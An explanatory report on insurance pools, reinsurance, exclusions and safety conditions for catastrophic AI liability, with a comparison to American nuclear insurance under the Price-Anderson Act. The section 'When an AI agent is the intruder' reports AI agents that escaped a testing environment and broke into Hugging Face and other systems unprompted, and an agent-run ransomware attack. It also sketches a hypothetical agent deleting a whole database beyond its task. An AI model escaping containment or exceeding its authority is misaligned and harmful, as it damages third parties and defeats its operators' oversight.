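# Insurance pools for catastrophic AI liability, and safety standards as conditions of cover

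## How insurers share large losses, and why AI strains them

An insurance pool is a group of insurers that jointly cover one class of risk, each taking a fixed share of the premiums and losses. Insurers form pools for risks too large for any one of them, as they have done for nuclear power since the 1950s. They could do the same for catastrophic AI liability, which means legal claims of hundreds of millions of dollars or more that arise from one AI failure or misuse, or from linked ones. Insurers in several countries would pool their reinsurance (the insurance that insurers themselves buy), so that money from many countries would help pay a judgment against an AI developer in one. They would also agree on which AI activities none of them will cover, and set safety standards as conditions of cover for the rest.

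The threshold of hundreds of millions follows the insurance trade's usage, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, led that work with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, so some of its contributors have a commercial interest in the paper's claims about what the market could achieve.

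### Policies and reinsurance

A company that buys liability insurance pays a premium, and in return the insurer pays damages that the company owes to others. The company pays the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Suppose a software firm has a $1 million retention and a $10 million limit above it, and a court orders it to pay $14 million. The firm pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the firm pays the remaining $3 million.

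Insurers pass part of the risk they take on to reinsurers, which reduces their concentrated exposures. Cutler and Zeckhauser, in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, describe the purpose of reinsurance as moving risks that are large for a whole society to those best able to bear them. Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and every loss. Under excess of loss, it pays only the part of a loss above a threshold, so that, as Cutler and Zeckhauser put it, the insurer bears the small losses and the reinsurer the large ones. On a $60 million claim, a 40% quota share pays the insurer $24 million, while cover for everything above $20 million pays $40 million. On a $5 million claim, the quota share pays $2 million and the excess cover pays nothing.

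### Pools, mutuals, captives and towers

These arrangements differ mainly in whose money is at stake. In a pool, the money belongs to insurers that also cover houses, ships and cars, and can offset a bad year in one line with good years in others. A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, so in a mutual of AI developers, each developer would pay for the others' accidents. That gives members a reason to monitor one another, but they may all have a bad year at the same time. A captive is an insurer that one or more companies own to insure themselves. If a single company owns the captive and the captive buys no reinsurance, the whole loss stays within that company's corporate group.

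A coverage tower is a stack of insurance contracts in which each layer pays only after the one below is used up. Any of these institutions can provide a layer. For example, a developer might keep the first $10 million of any loss, with one insurer covering the next $40 million, a second covering the $150 million above that, and a pool covering everything from $200 million to $1 billion. For a $300 million judgment, the developer would pay $10 million, the two insurers $40 million and $150 million, and the pool $100 million. Trout and colleagues think that towers for businesses using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, provided insurers first build shared data, standards and testing methods.

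### What makes a risk insurable

Ideally, an insurer covers a large number of similar, independent risks. The losses should be accidental and definite, the insurer should be able to calculate their probability, and buyers should be able to afford the premium. *6.3 Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, a textbook chapter, also includes the requirement that a catastrophe cannot occur, but notes that most insured risks meet such requirements only approximately. Governments can insure risks that are further from the ideal, because they can make people buy cover and subsidise it from taxes.

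Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out a fuller checklist of nine tests in 1982. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) summarises what each one requires. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, applied the tests to generative AI.

| Test | Requirement (Biener and colleagues) | Difficulty with generative AI (Geneva Association) |
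|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Independent, predictable losses | Unforeseen failures that spread fast across policyholders |
| Maximum loss | Manageable for the insurer's solvency | Long-lasting errors or malicious code in critical sectors |
| Average loss | Moderate | Costly incidents, with little history to estimate from |
| Frequency | Enough loss events | Scarce data now, probably enough in the medium term |
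| Information | No excessive moral hazard or adverse selection | Proprietary systems that insurers struggle to verify |
| Premium | Recovers costs, yet affordable | Extra charge for uncertainty, hard on small firms |
| Limit | Acceptable to buyers | Insurers hesitant to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Consistent with social values | Harmful or biased output |
| Law | Permits the cover | Unsettled copyright, liability and AI law |

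Adverse selection, in the fifth row, is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to seek the most cover. The Geneva Association rated the maximum loss, the average loss and the information gap as the worst problems. It called these ratings subjective, and they do rest on judgement about a technology with hardly any claims history.

By AIUC's own index, incidents involving the most capable AI models grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think that the worst single losses are growing, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. That growth matters more to a catastrophe pool than the falling incident rate, and a long record of small claims would reveal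 little about it. The risk also changes while insurers collect data. On figures that Trout and colleagues cite, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

A risk that passes the tests may still go uninsured, because insurers must also want the business. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, observed that an insurer sets its own limits of insurability, directly or indirectly, through its business policy. Insurers' willingness to cover a risk can disappear quickly. According to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, more than 40 insurers had a reinsurance pool for pollution liability in the United States in the early 1980s, but the market had collapsed by the end of 1984 after London reinsurers withdrew.

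### A thousand policies and one shared model

Of all the tests, independence has the largest effect on how much money an insurer must hold to pay claims. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount, it will face ten claims a year on average, for an expected annual loss of $100 million.

Suppose first that the claims are independent. The number of claims has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, which at $10 million a claim comes to about $31 million. Losses exceed $190 million in about one year in 300. By the law of large numbers, the more independent policies the insurer adds, the smaller the swings in its losses become relative to its premium income.

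Now suppose that all 1,000 policyholders use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in it triggers every claim at once. The expected loss is still $100 million, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation is about $995 million, and selling more policies doesn't reduce it relative to premiums.

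A shared defect greatly increases the capital an insurer needs. Suppose the insurer wants enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If claims are independent, it needs about $190 million, of which premiums supply $100 million and the owners $90 million. With the shared defect it needs the full $10 billion, and the owners must supply $9.9 billion of it. If the owners want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, total premiums must rise by about $7 million in the first case and $792 million in the second. The expected loss per policy is $100,000 in both cases, but the premium before expenses goes from about $107,000 to about $892,000. Few customers would pay about nine times the expected loss, so the insurer would probably lower its coverage limits or leave the market.

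Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two cases, but a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of policies would raise the standard deviation from $31 million to about $104 million. The AI market is also concentrated, with three model providers accounting for over 80% of deployments, according to a figure cited by Trout and colleagues. If an insurer spread the 1,000 policies evenly over three models, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a defect that triggers all its policies, it would still face about a 3% annual chance of losing $3.3 billion or more.

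Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the risk that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once. The size of this risk for AI is uncertain, because a defect may do damage in one use of a model and none in another, and not every failure leads to a valid legal claim. Older technology is only a loose guide. Biener and colleagues found that 16.8% of 994 recorded cyber losses were connected with a loss at another firm, but their data end in 2009. Trout and colleagues are worried enough about accumulation to recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers. That would protect insurers but leave losses from shared defects uninsured, which is much of the case for a pool.

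A pool, however, divides a loss without making it smaller. If 100 insurers took equal shares of the $10 billion, each would owe $100 million, which a large insurer could survive, but together they would still have to commit the full amount. Reinsurance across borders ordinarily also diversifies risk. Berliner explained that reinsurers spread their business over many countries because they need many independent risks. An earthquake in Japan, for example, does not damage buildings in Italy. But if AI pools in Tokyo and Milan reinsured each other and their policyholders used the same model, both pools would be exposed to the same event. The arrangement would increase capacity, the sum the market is willing to put at risk, but add little diversification.

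### Insurance and the incentive to take care

Policyholders have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the potential problem grows with the limit, so it is severe for a pool that exists to offer very high limits. The usual remedy, making the policyholder pay the first part of every loss, may not suit catastrophes. Zeckhauser (1996) argued in *Insurance and Catastrophes* that where the policyholder's own efforts do most to prevent the largest losses, the policyholder should bear some of the risk when losses are high, even if the insurer has infinite resources. A developer with a $10 million retention pays the same amount for a $1 billion loss as for a $10 million one. If it instead kept a tenth of every loss, it would pay $100 million of the $1 billion.

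That remedy assumes that the developer can pay. A company that cannot pay the damages it may owe is called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it less. For example, a company worth $1 billion might sell a product that has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 billion of harm. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, but it saves the company only $5 million, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $1 billion. The company would turn down the safeguard if it cost $6 million a year. If the company had to insure against the full $10 billion, and the premium reflected its risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by about $50 million a year. The company has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

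This is the basis for a larger claim, that insurers can act as private regulators. They can charge riskier customers more and refuse the worst. They can also inspect, require particular safety practices as conditions of cover, and decline to pay when a policyholder has broken the terms. For generative AI, the Geneva Association suggests model audits, outside certification, duties to report and restrictions on use. Trout, who works at AIUC but states that the company did not fund this research, notes that insurance reduces harm overall only if the care insurers induce outweighs the care lost to moral hazard. Nobody disputes that this sometimes happens, but there is disagreement about how often, and much of the evidence comes from cyber insurance. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that reduced liability more than danger.

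Trout expects the effect to be strongest for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because buyers put less pressure on a company over harms to strangers than over harms to themselves. He also thinks that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, will not come under this kind of supervision by default. One obstacle is that an insurer can lose a customer to a laxer rival if it alone demands an expensive safeguard. A pool might help, because insurers that share a set of conditions do not undercut one another on safety, but competition authorities may object to such agreements.

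### Losses that money cannot cover

Insurance pays money after a loss, so it suits harms for which a court can name a sum and somebody can pay it, such as a hospital's corrupted records or a bank's lost funds. It suits a death less well, though courts do award damages to the family. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for losses below roughly $50 billion, such as those from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover for losses above that level. Their examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001 (roughly $150 billion in US losses), the COVID-19 pandemic ($20 trillion), and AI scenarios such as a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen. These figures are economic losses. Legal claims could be much smaller,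 because many of those harmed would have nobody to sue, or would have a contract that caps what the supplier owes.

No one could bring or pay a claim after human extinction, so no institution can insure against it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that covering smaller risks correlated with extinction may help to control it. That could hold where the same safeguard prevents both the smaller accident and the larger one. However, an insurer's financial incentive to prevent larger losses ends at its policy limit, well short of extinction. An insurer with a $1 billion limit owes $1 billion whether the harm comes to $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it earns nothing by requiring a precaution that would only reduce the harm from $2 trillion to $2 billion.

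## What insurers now cover and refuse in AI

In late 2026, most of the insurance that would pay for an AI failure is in policies not written with AI in mind. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes three groups of insurers that RAND, an American research institute, identified when it studied how insurers are responding to AI. Some exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group uses policies that do neither. The same insurer may exclude AI in one line of business and cover it in another.

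### Silent cover

Silent cover is insurers' term for cover that may oblige them to pay for AI losses even though the policy doesn't mention AI and they didn't charge for the risk. For example, an accountant may be insured against claims for negligent advice. If the accountant passes on a chatbot's mistake and the client sues, the insurer probably has to pay, though it never asked about chatbots or charged for them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

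The article doesn't explain how Aon reached its figure. The figure is a share of *insured* AI risk, so it doesn't show how much AI risk is uninsured. Aon also earns money by arranging policies, including those that would replace silent cover. Trout and colleagues also think that the vast majority of risk from AI agents sits in silent cover, but three of them work at Aon, so this is hardly independent support. They found the exposure concentrated in four kinds of policy, which Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* lists: cyber insurance, general liability, directors' and officers' liability (for executives sued over how they ran a company), and technology errors and omissions (for suppliers sued over faulty products or services).

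A policyholder can't rely on silent cover. According to Hinton's account of the RAND study, a silent policy might pay, but silence makes a dispute more likely because the outcome depends on wording that predates the technology. There are also gaps between policies. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that technology errors and omissions policies suit the vendors of AI tools rather than the companies using them. Product liability insurance may pay when AI controls a physical device such as a car, but not when an algorithm causes only financial loss or discrimination.

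In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, since "silent" policies, which don't mention AI, already cover much of it and express AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but silent cover can't pay more than the limits companies already buy, which were set for other risks. It also makes accumulation risk harder to see, because an insurer that never asked which AI models its customers use can't add up what it would owe if one model failed.

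### The exclusion forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that appears in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, the ordinary cover businesses buy against claims by people they have harmed. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what three of these exclusions remove from cover. The examples below are invented.

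| Form | Claims removed, if they arise from generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer follows a shop chatbot's advice and is burned |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A ladder built to an AI-generated design collapses |

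The CG 40 48 exclusion applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a group of wrongs that includes defamation. An insurer that attached only this exclusion would still have to consider a claim from a customer who was burned.

WR Berkley, an American insurer, filed a much broader exclusion for its specialty lines. Hinton reports that it applies to every aspect of AI, from development and deployment to vendor relationships, employee training, public statements about AI and compliance with AI regulation. If shareholders sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do, or for disclosing too little about it, the exclusion would apply even if no AI system had malfunctioned.

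AIG and Great American also asked regulators to allow AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. AIG said it had no plan to use its exclusion. According to Hindustan Times, an AIG spokesman explained in 2026 that the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, which gives it the option of using them later.

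Much of the disagreement about how far insurers have retreated arises because insurers can file an exclusion without using it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, yet describes their rollout so far as limited. Sources told Insurance Insider that they did not often see insurers using the exclusions in the United States. Strong competition for liability business made it unattractive to offer customers less cover.

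By contrast, *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, states that most large insurers have adopted the ISO wording or something broader. RAND had no data on how many had done so. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that many companies have lost AI cover anyway, but her company sells underwriters the evidence they would need to price AI risk. The reports that exclusions are seeing limited use seem more credible, but they are anecdotal and describe a market in which insurers are competing for customers. If a large loss changed that, insurers would have thousands of exclusions ready to use.

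How much an exclusion removes can depend on its exact wording. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a kind of loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. If a delivery driver following a route planned by AI hits a cyclist, the claim is for careless driving, but an insurer might argue that it arose out of the route. The ISO forms may also be too narrow for their purpose. A British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the forms deal with chatbots and generative AI but don't effectively exclude agents, and Verisk is considering further exclusions that would.

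Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop AI exclusions from spreading. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Insurers planning to jointly refuse cover for certain AI activities would have to consider brokers' opposition as well as competition law.

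### Incidents, lawsuits and claims so far

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined records of AI incidents, American lawsuits, enacted state laws, and the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. The forms come from the admitted market, where licensed insurers submit their wording for review. They show which insurers exclude AI, but RAND had to infer by elimination which ones don't mention it. One of the report's two researchers, Sasha Romanosky, also co-wrote the AIUC-led paper by Trout and colleagues.

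Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) were about misinformation and deepfakes, whereas 150 of 249 lawsuits over the technology (60%) alleged that developers had infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. Neither count measures insured losses. Deepfakes of famous people are more likely to make the news than a wrong figure in an invoice, and RAND cautions that not all the incidents have been confirmed. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that companies that only use AI barely appear in the data, although they make up most of an ordinary broker's clients.

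RAND traced the harms to six root causes: model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, malicious fraud and deception, and mismanagement. It also describes five mechanisms by which AI could produce many claims at once, and these matter more for a catastrophe pool. They include universal attacks, which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems, and dependence on common models and cloud providers, so that one failure reaches every customer. AI can also amplify existing kinds of cyberattack, for instance by finding software flaws faster. Another mechanism is legal shock, in which a court ruling or enforcement action suddenly makes a widespread practice grounds for claims against many companies.

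A legal shock can cause losses without any malfunction. If a court held that a common way of collecting training data was unlawful, every developer that had used it could face claims, however safe its models were. Safety standards set as conditions of cover would not prevent such a loss, so a pool would have to exclude it or charge for it separately. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, has its own list of six families of AI events, including regulatory and output failures, physical damage, attacks and the failure of a supplier.

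AI-related claims are still modest. The insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost the industry around $100 million, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). AI would not be among commercial insurers' 20 largest causes of loss on current claims data, but it rose from tenth to second in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks.

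Allianz argues that the claims data understate AI losses because insurers often record them under cyber, crime or product liability. This is plausible where cover is silent, since an insurer that doesn't ask about AI when it sells a policy may not ask when it pays a claim.

### Policies written for AI

A growing number of insurers sell affirmative cover, which is insurance that explicitly covers AI losses. The table draws on Hinton's account of the RAND study and, for Cowbell, on National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

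| Insurer and buyers | Losses covered |
|---|---|
| Munich Re, for AI developers and users | Underperforming models, invented output, bias, privacy and intellectual property violations, harmful content |
| AXA XL, for firms building their own AI applications | Poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data, breaches of the EU AI Act |
| Coalition, as an addition to existing cover | AI-related security failures, and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
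| Cowbell, for smaller American firms using AI agents (from January 2027) | Agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, exposed data, inaccurate or unsafe output |

Specialists such as AIUC, Armilla and Testudo sell AI policies too. AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and Testudo is affiliated with it. RAND found no standalone AI policy in the admitted market's filings, so these specialists were selling their policies outside it.

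Bloomberg Law describes some AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder can't explain. The black-box exclusion would be a problem for a frontier developer. Anthropic conceded in its share prospectus, filed in October 2026, that developers cannot fully control any given output.

Policy limits are a bigger obstacle for the largest developers. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times, while catastrophic liability begins in the hundreds of millions. A developer might combine several such policies in a tower, but ten of them would provide only $500 million.

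George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, says the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist. Studer of Marsh also sees too little capacity, though he says this is changing. Both men would profit from a larger market, but the Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it could face, and that some AI companies had considered setting aside investors' money instead (cited in Tufts Now, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims*, 2026).

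Anthropic gives a stronger warning about catastrophes in its prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning isn't a measurement of the market. But it is consistent with what the brokers say.

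Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and its insurance didn't fully cover the sum, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was 30 times Munich Re's limit, but it arose from how Anthropic obtained training data, so it shows how large claims against a developer can be rather than what an AI accident would probably cost. Anthropic's prospectus also lists uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear someone else's losses without limit.

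### When an AI agent is the intruder

During 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in Australia and the United States, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it. Cyber policies usually cover losses from attacks, so lawyers had to ask whether an agent can be an attacker and whether its access was unauthorised.

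For the victim, both answers are probably yes. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that typical cyber policies are triggered by unauthorised access, malicious code or a denial-of-service attack, whoever or whatever is behind it. Hugging Face had not allowed the agents in, so their access was unauthorised whether or not a person sent them. Insurers widely exclude attacks by states, but they have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would stop a victim like Hugging Face from claiming.

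The wording is less helpful when a company's own agent does the damage. Suppose a firm gives an agent the password to its database and tells it to remove duplicate records, and the agent deletes everything. The firm authorised the access but not the deletion, so an insurer could argue that there was no unauthorised access. Cowbell's new policy is aimed at this kind of case.

A company whose AI agent attacks a third party is in a weaker insurance position than the victim. Stewarts think the company's cyber policy won't automatically pay for harm to others. Its errors and omissions policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, so a claimant would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack. General liability insurance might cover the harm, depending on the legal basis of the claim. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* notes that one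 such event can be a cyber, product liability and professional liability matter at once, which gives each insurer a reason to argue that another should pay.

Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder caused intentionally. An AI agent may plan a break-in over hundreds of steps, but Stewarts argue that, as a starting point, its conduct should not count as intentional wrongdoing by the company, because intent is a state of a human mind. No settled case law confirms this. Courts may look instead at the instructions and supervision people gave the system.

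In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for harm from testing or using advanced models. Victims' claims would be easier to win because they would not have to prove carelessness, but a policy that pays only for negligent acts might not cover those claims.

For a large attack, the amount of cover also depends on how many events the insurer counts. Suppose agents break into 1,000 companies and do $100,000 of damage to each, and the operator's policy has a $250,000 retention and a $20 million limit, both per event. If the whole campaign is one event, the loss is $100 million and the insurer pays the full $20 million. If each break-in is a separate event, every loss falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. With $1 million of damage at each company, counting separate events would instead favour the policyholder. The insurer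 would owe $750,000 for each, or $750 million in total, unless the policy also capped the annual total. A pool would therefore need to define an event before it could work out how much its members had at risk.

Such attacks could spread widely. In July the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. As Artzt and deVadoss describe it, the agent destroyed a database and threw away the encryption key, so paying a ransom would not have recovered the data. It got in through a flaw that already had a fix and credentials that nobody had changed, weaknesses common to many systems.

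### Why insurers refuse

Insurers have three main reasons to refuse AI risks, and a pool would help with them to different degrees. The first is that they can't calculate a price because, as Tufts Now notes, they lack reliable data for predicting losses. Data on small, frequent errors should improve as claims come in, and insurers can already price some policies by testing an AI model's error rate in simulations. Data on the largest losses may not improve. The reinsurer Gen Re points out that no model on which many systems depend has yet failed at scale, so there is no record from which to derive a probability, and any figure a mathematical model produces will rest on an assumption.

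Accumulation risk is a separate reason to refuse cover, because a defect shared by many policyholders can be too costly to insure even when an insurer knows how likely it is. Tom's Hardware reports that insurers requested the exclusions because they feared correlated losses. The same risk explains why Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude failures at upstream model providers even as they sell more AI cover. A pool could help most with these losses by dividing them among its members.

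Unclear law is the third reason, and it probably explains the breadth of Berkley's wording better than accumulation does, since a dispute over employee training or a company's public statements would usually concern one company at a time. If an insurer can't tell which AI claims courts will uphold, a very broad exclusion means it doesn't have to guess. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas identifies foreseeability and causation as the parts of accident law that AI strains most. In the United States, it is also unclear how far AI companies are protected by Section 230, a 1996 provision that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less because they contribute materially to the content. A pool could share the cost of this uncertainty among its members, but only courts and legislatures can remove it.

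### Whether exclusions slow adoption

Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. He thinks insurers have become the country's most important de facto regulators of AI use, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal" when they could set standards that would let companies insure AI.

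There is little evidence of a slowdown so far. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption, but they said they did so because they feared errors and malfunctions, which managers might fear with or without insurance. The same paper reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. Insurers have apparently made little use of their exclusions, so Allen's prediction has not been tested much.

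Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if it set off a wider slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. They compare such a withdrawal to the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

A more sceptical view is that warnings about missing cover help sell new products. AIUC, Testudo and Kenneally's company all have something to sell to people who believe the warnings, and an insurer that excludes AI from an old policy can charge to restore the cover. Stewarts advise businesses not to assume that every exposure to AI agents needs a new product. Bloomberg Law thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which don't mention AI but which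 insurers can still use against AI claims.

Sceptics of a shortage of cover currently have the better case when it comes to ordinary companies whose policies cover AI risks without naming them. Their case is weaker for frontier developers, because would-be buyers as well as sellers report a shortage, and the sums involved far exceed any limit publicly offered.

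## American nuclear insurance: pool, industry levy and operators' mutual

In the 1950s, American electricity companies faced a shortage of liability cover much like the one frontier developers report now. Congress ended the federal monopoly on reactors in 1954, but one bad accident could bankrupt a utility, and insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of capacity. In 1956 insurers formed a pool with $60 million of capacity, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Much of the report's account of insurance came from the pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), so the report's praise for the system partly reflects the pool's own view.

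Utilities still considered $60 million inadequate, but insurers had good reasons not to offer more. They had only a few reactors to cover, no record of losses, and a worst case far larger than anything they had insured.

### What the Price-Anderson Act exchanged

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell on reasonable terms. In return, it capped the total that all companies could owe the public for one accident. The first cap was $560 million, of which insurers would pay $60 million and the federal government up to $500 million. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress recognised that the risk of extraordinary liability would otherwise make insurance prohibitively expensive and thwart the development of nuclear energy.

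The system also concentrates responsibility on the operator, through insurance rather than by forbidding claims against anyone else. Lawyers call this economic channelling. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims can sue the valve's manufacturer, but the operator's policy covers the manufacturer and anyone else who contributed to the accident, except the US government.

Channelling reduces accumulation risk. If 20 suppliers had each bought a $60 million policy from the same group of insurers, one accident could have cost the group $1.2 billion. With one policy per site, insurers know the most they can lose and can commit more money to that policy. They also don't face claims from the accident through other policies, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

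After a severe release, insurers and operators waive most of their usual defences, so claimants have to show only that nuclear material from the plant caused their injury or damage, which amounts to strict liability. One federal district court hears all the claims. But courts have dismissed claims under the Act for emotional distress without physical injury. Insurers value this restriction because fear of radiation could produce a great many such claims.

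### Who pays after an accident

ANI now provides $500 million of cover per site. It is a joint underwriting association rather than an insurance company, so it issues policies and handles claims while its members supply the money. In 2019 it had 23 members, each responsible only for its own share of a loss, so if one went bankrupt the others wouldn't owe more. Members kept 66% of the risk under each policy that year. They passed 27.1% to the operators' own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and the remaining 6.9% to reinsurers worldwide, including foreign insurance pools.

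For claims above $500 million, reactor owners pay a levy, which the industry calls a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident. Each owner owes the same amount per reactor, up to about $158 million, so the levy could raise about $15 billion from the 95 participating reactors. If a court finds that claims may exceed that, owners pay a 5% surcharge, which would bring the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total, including ANI's layer, to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry is not liable beyond that total. Congress has committed to determining whether victims need more relief, but it has not promised to pay.

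The table works through two invented accidents with these figures. It leaves out a treaty fund that could add up to about $57 million.

| Source of money | $8 billion in claims | $20 billion in claims |
|---|---|---|
| ANI policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Levy on 95 reactors | $7.5 billion (about $79 million each) | $15 billion (about $158 million each) |
| 5% surcharge | None | $0.75 billion (about $7.9 million each) |
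| Left for Congress to consider | None | About $3.7 billion |

In the $8 billion accident, a company with ten reactors would owe about $790 million even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The company responsible would pay no more per reactor than anyone else. If it owned only the damaged reactor, its levy would be about 1% of the claims, so liability alone would give it little reason to take care. When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1978, it answered a similar objection by saying that the Act left safety licensing untouched and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss.

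The money might also arrive slowly. In 2020 the Act limited each year's levy to about $20.5 million per reactor, and at that rate owners would take almost four years to pay $79 million each. ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident if some owners defaulted, but it could recover that money with interest. The total the levy can raise falls by $158 million each time a reactor closes and leaves the programme.

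Despite these weaknesses, almost all the growth in capacity since 1957 has come from the levy. The pool's original limit of $60 million was worth more than $500 million in 2019 prices, but its limit in 2019 was only $450 million, even after six decades with few large claims. Congress created the levy in 1975, and by November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, private money had replaced the government's promise to pay.

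Arceneaux and colleagues credit the pool with more than 60 years of stable cover. It raised its limit after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and kept selling policies during the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. But several members left after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ANI limited its terrorism cover to a single sum shared by all its policyholders until Congress created a backstop for terrorism losses in 2002. ANI would probably restore that limit if the backstop ended.

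### How insurers inspect and price a reactor

In 2025 the average annual premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, and about $1.5 million across all sites. Underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, containment, location and operating record. Size and location usually affect the premium most, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. The operator can do little to change either factor after construction.

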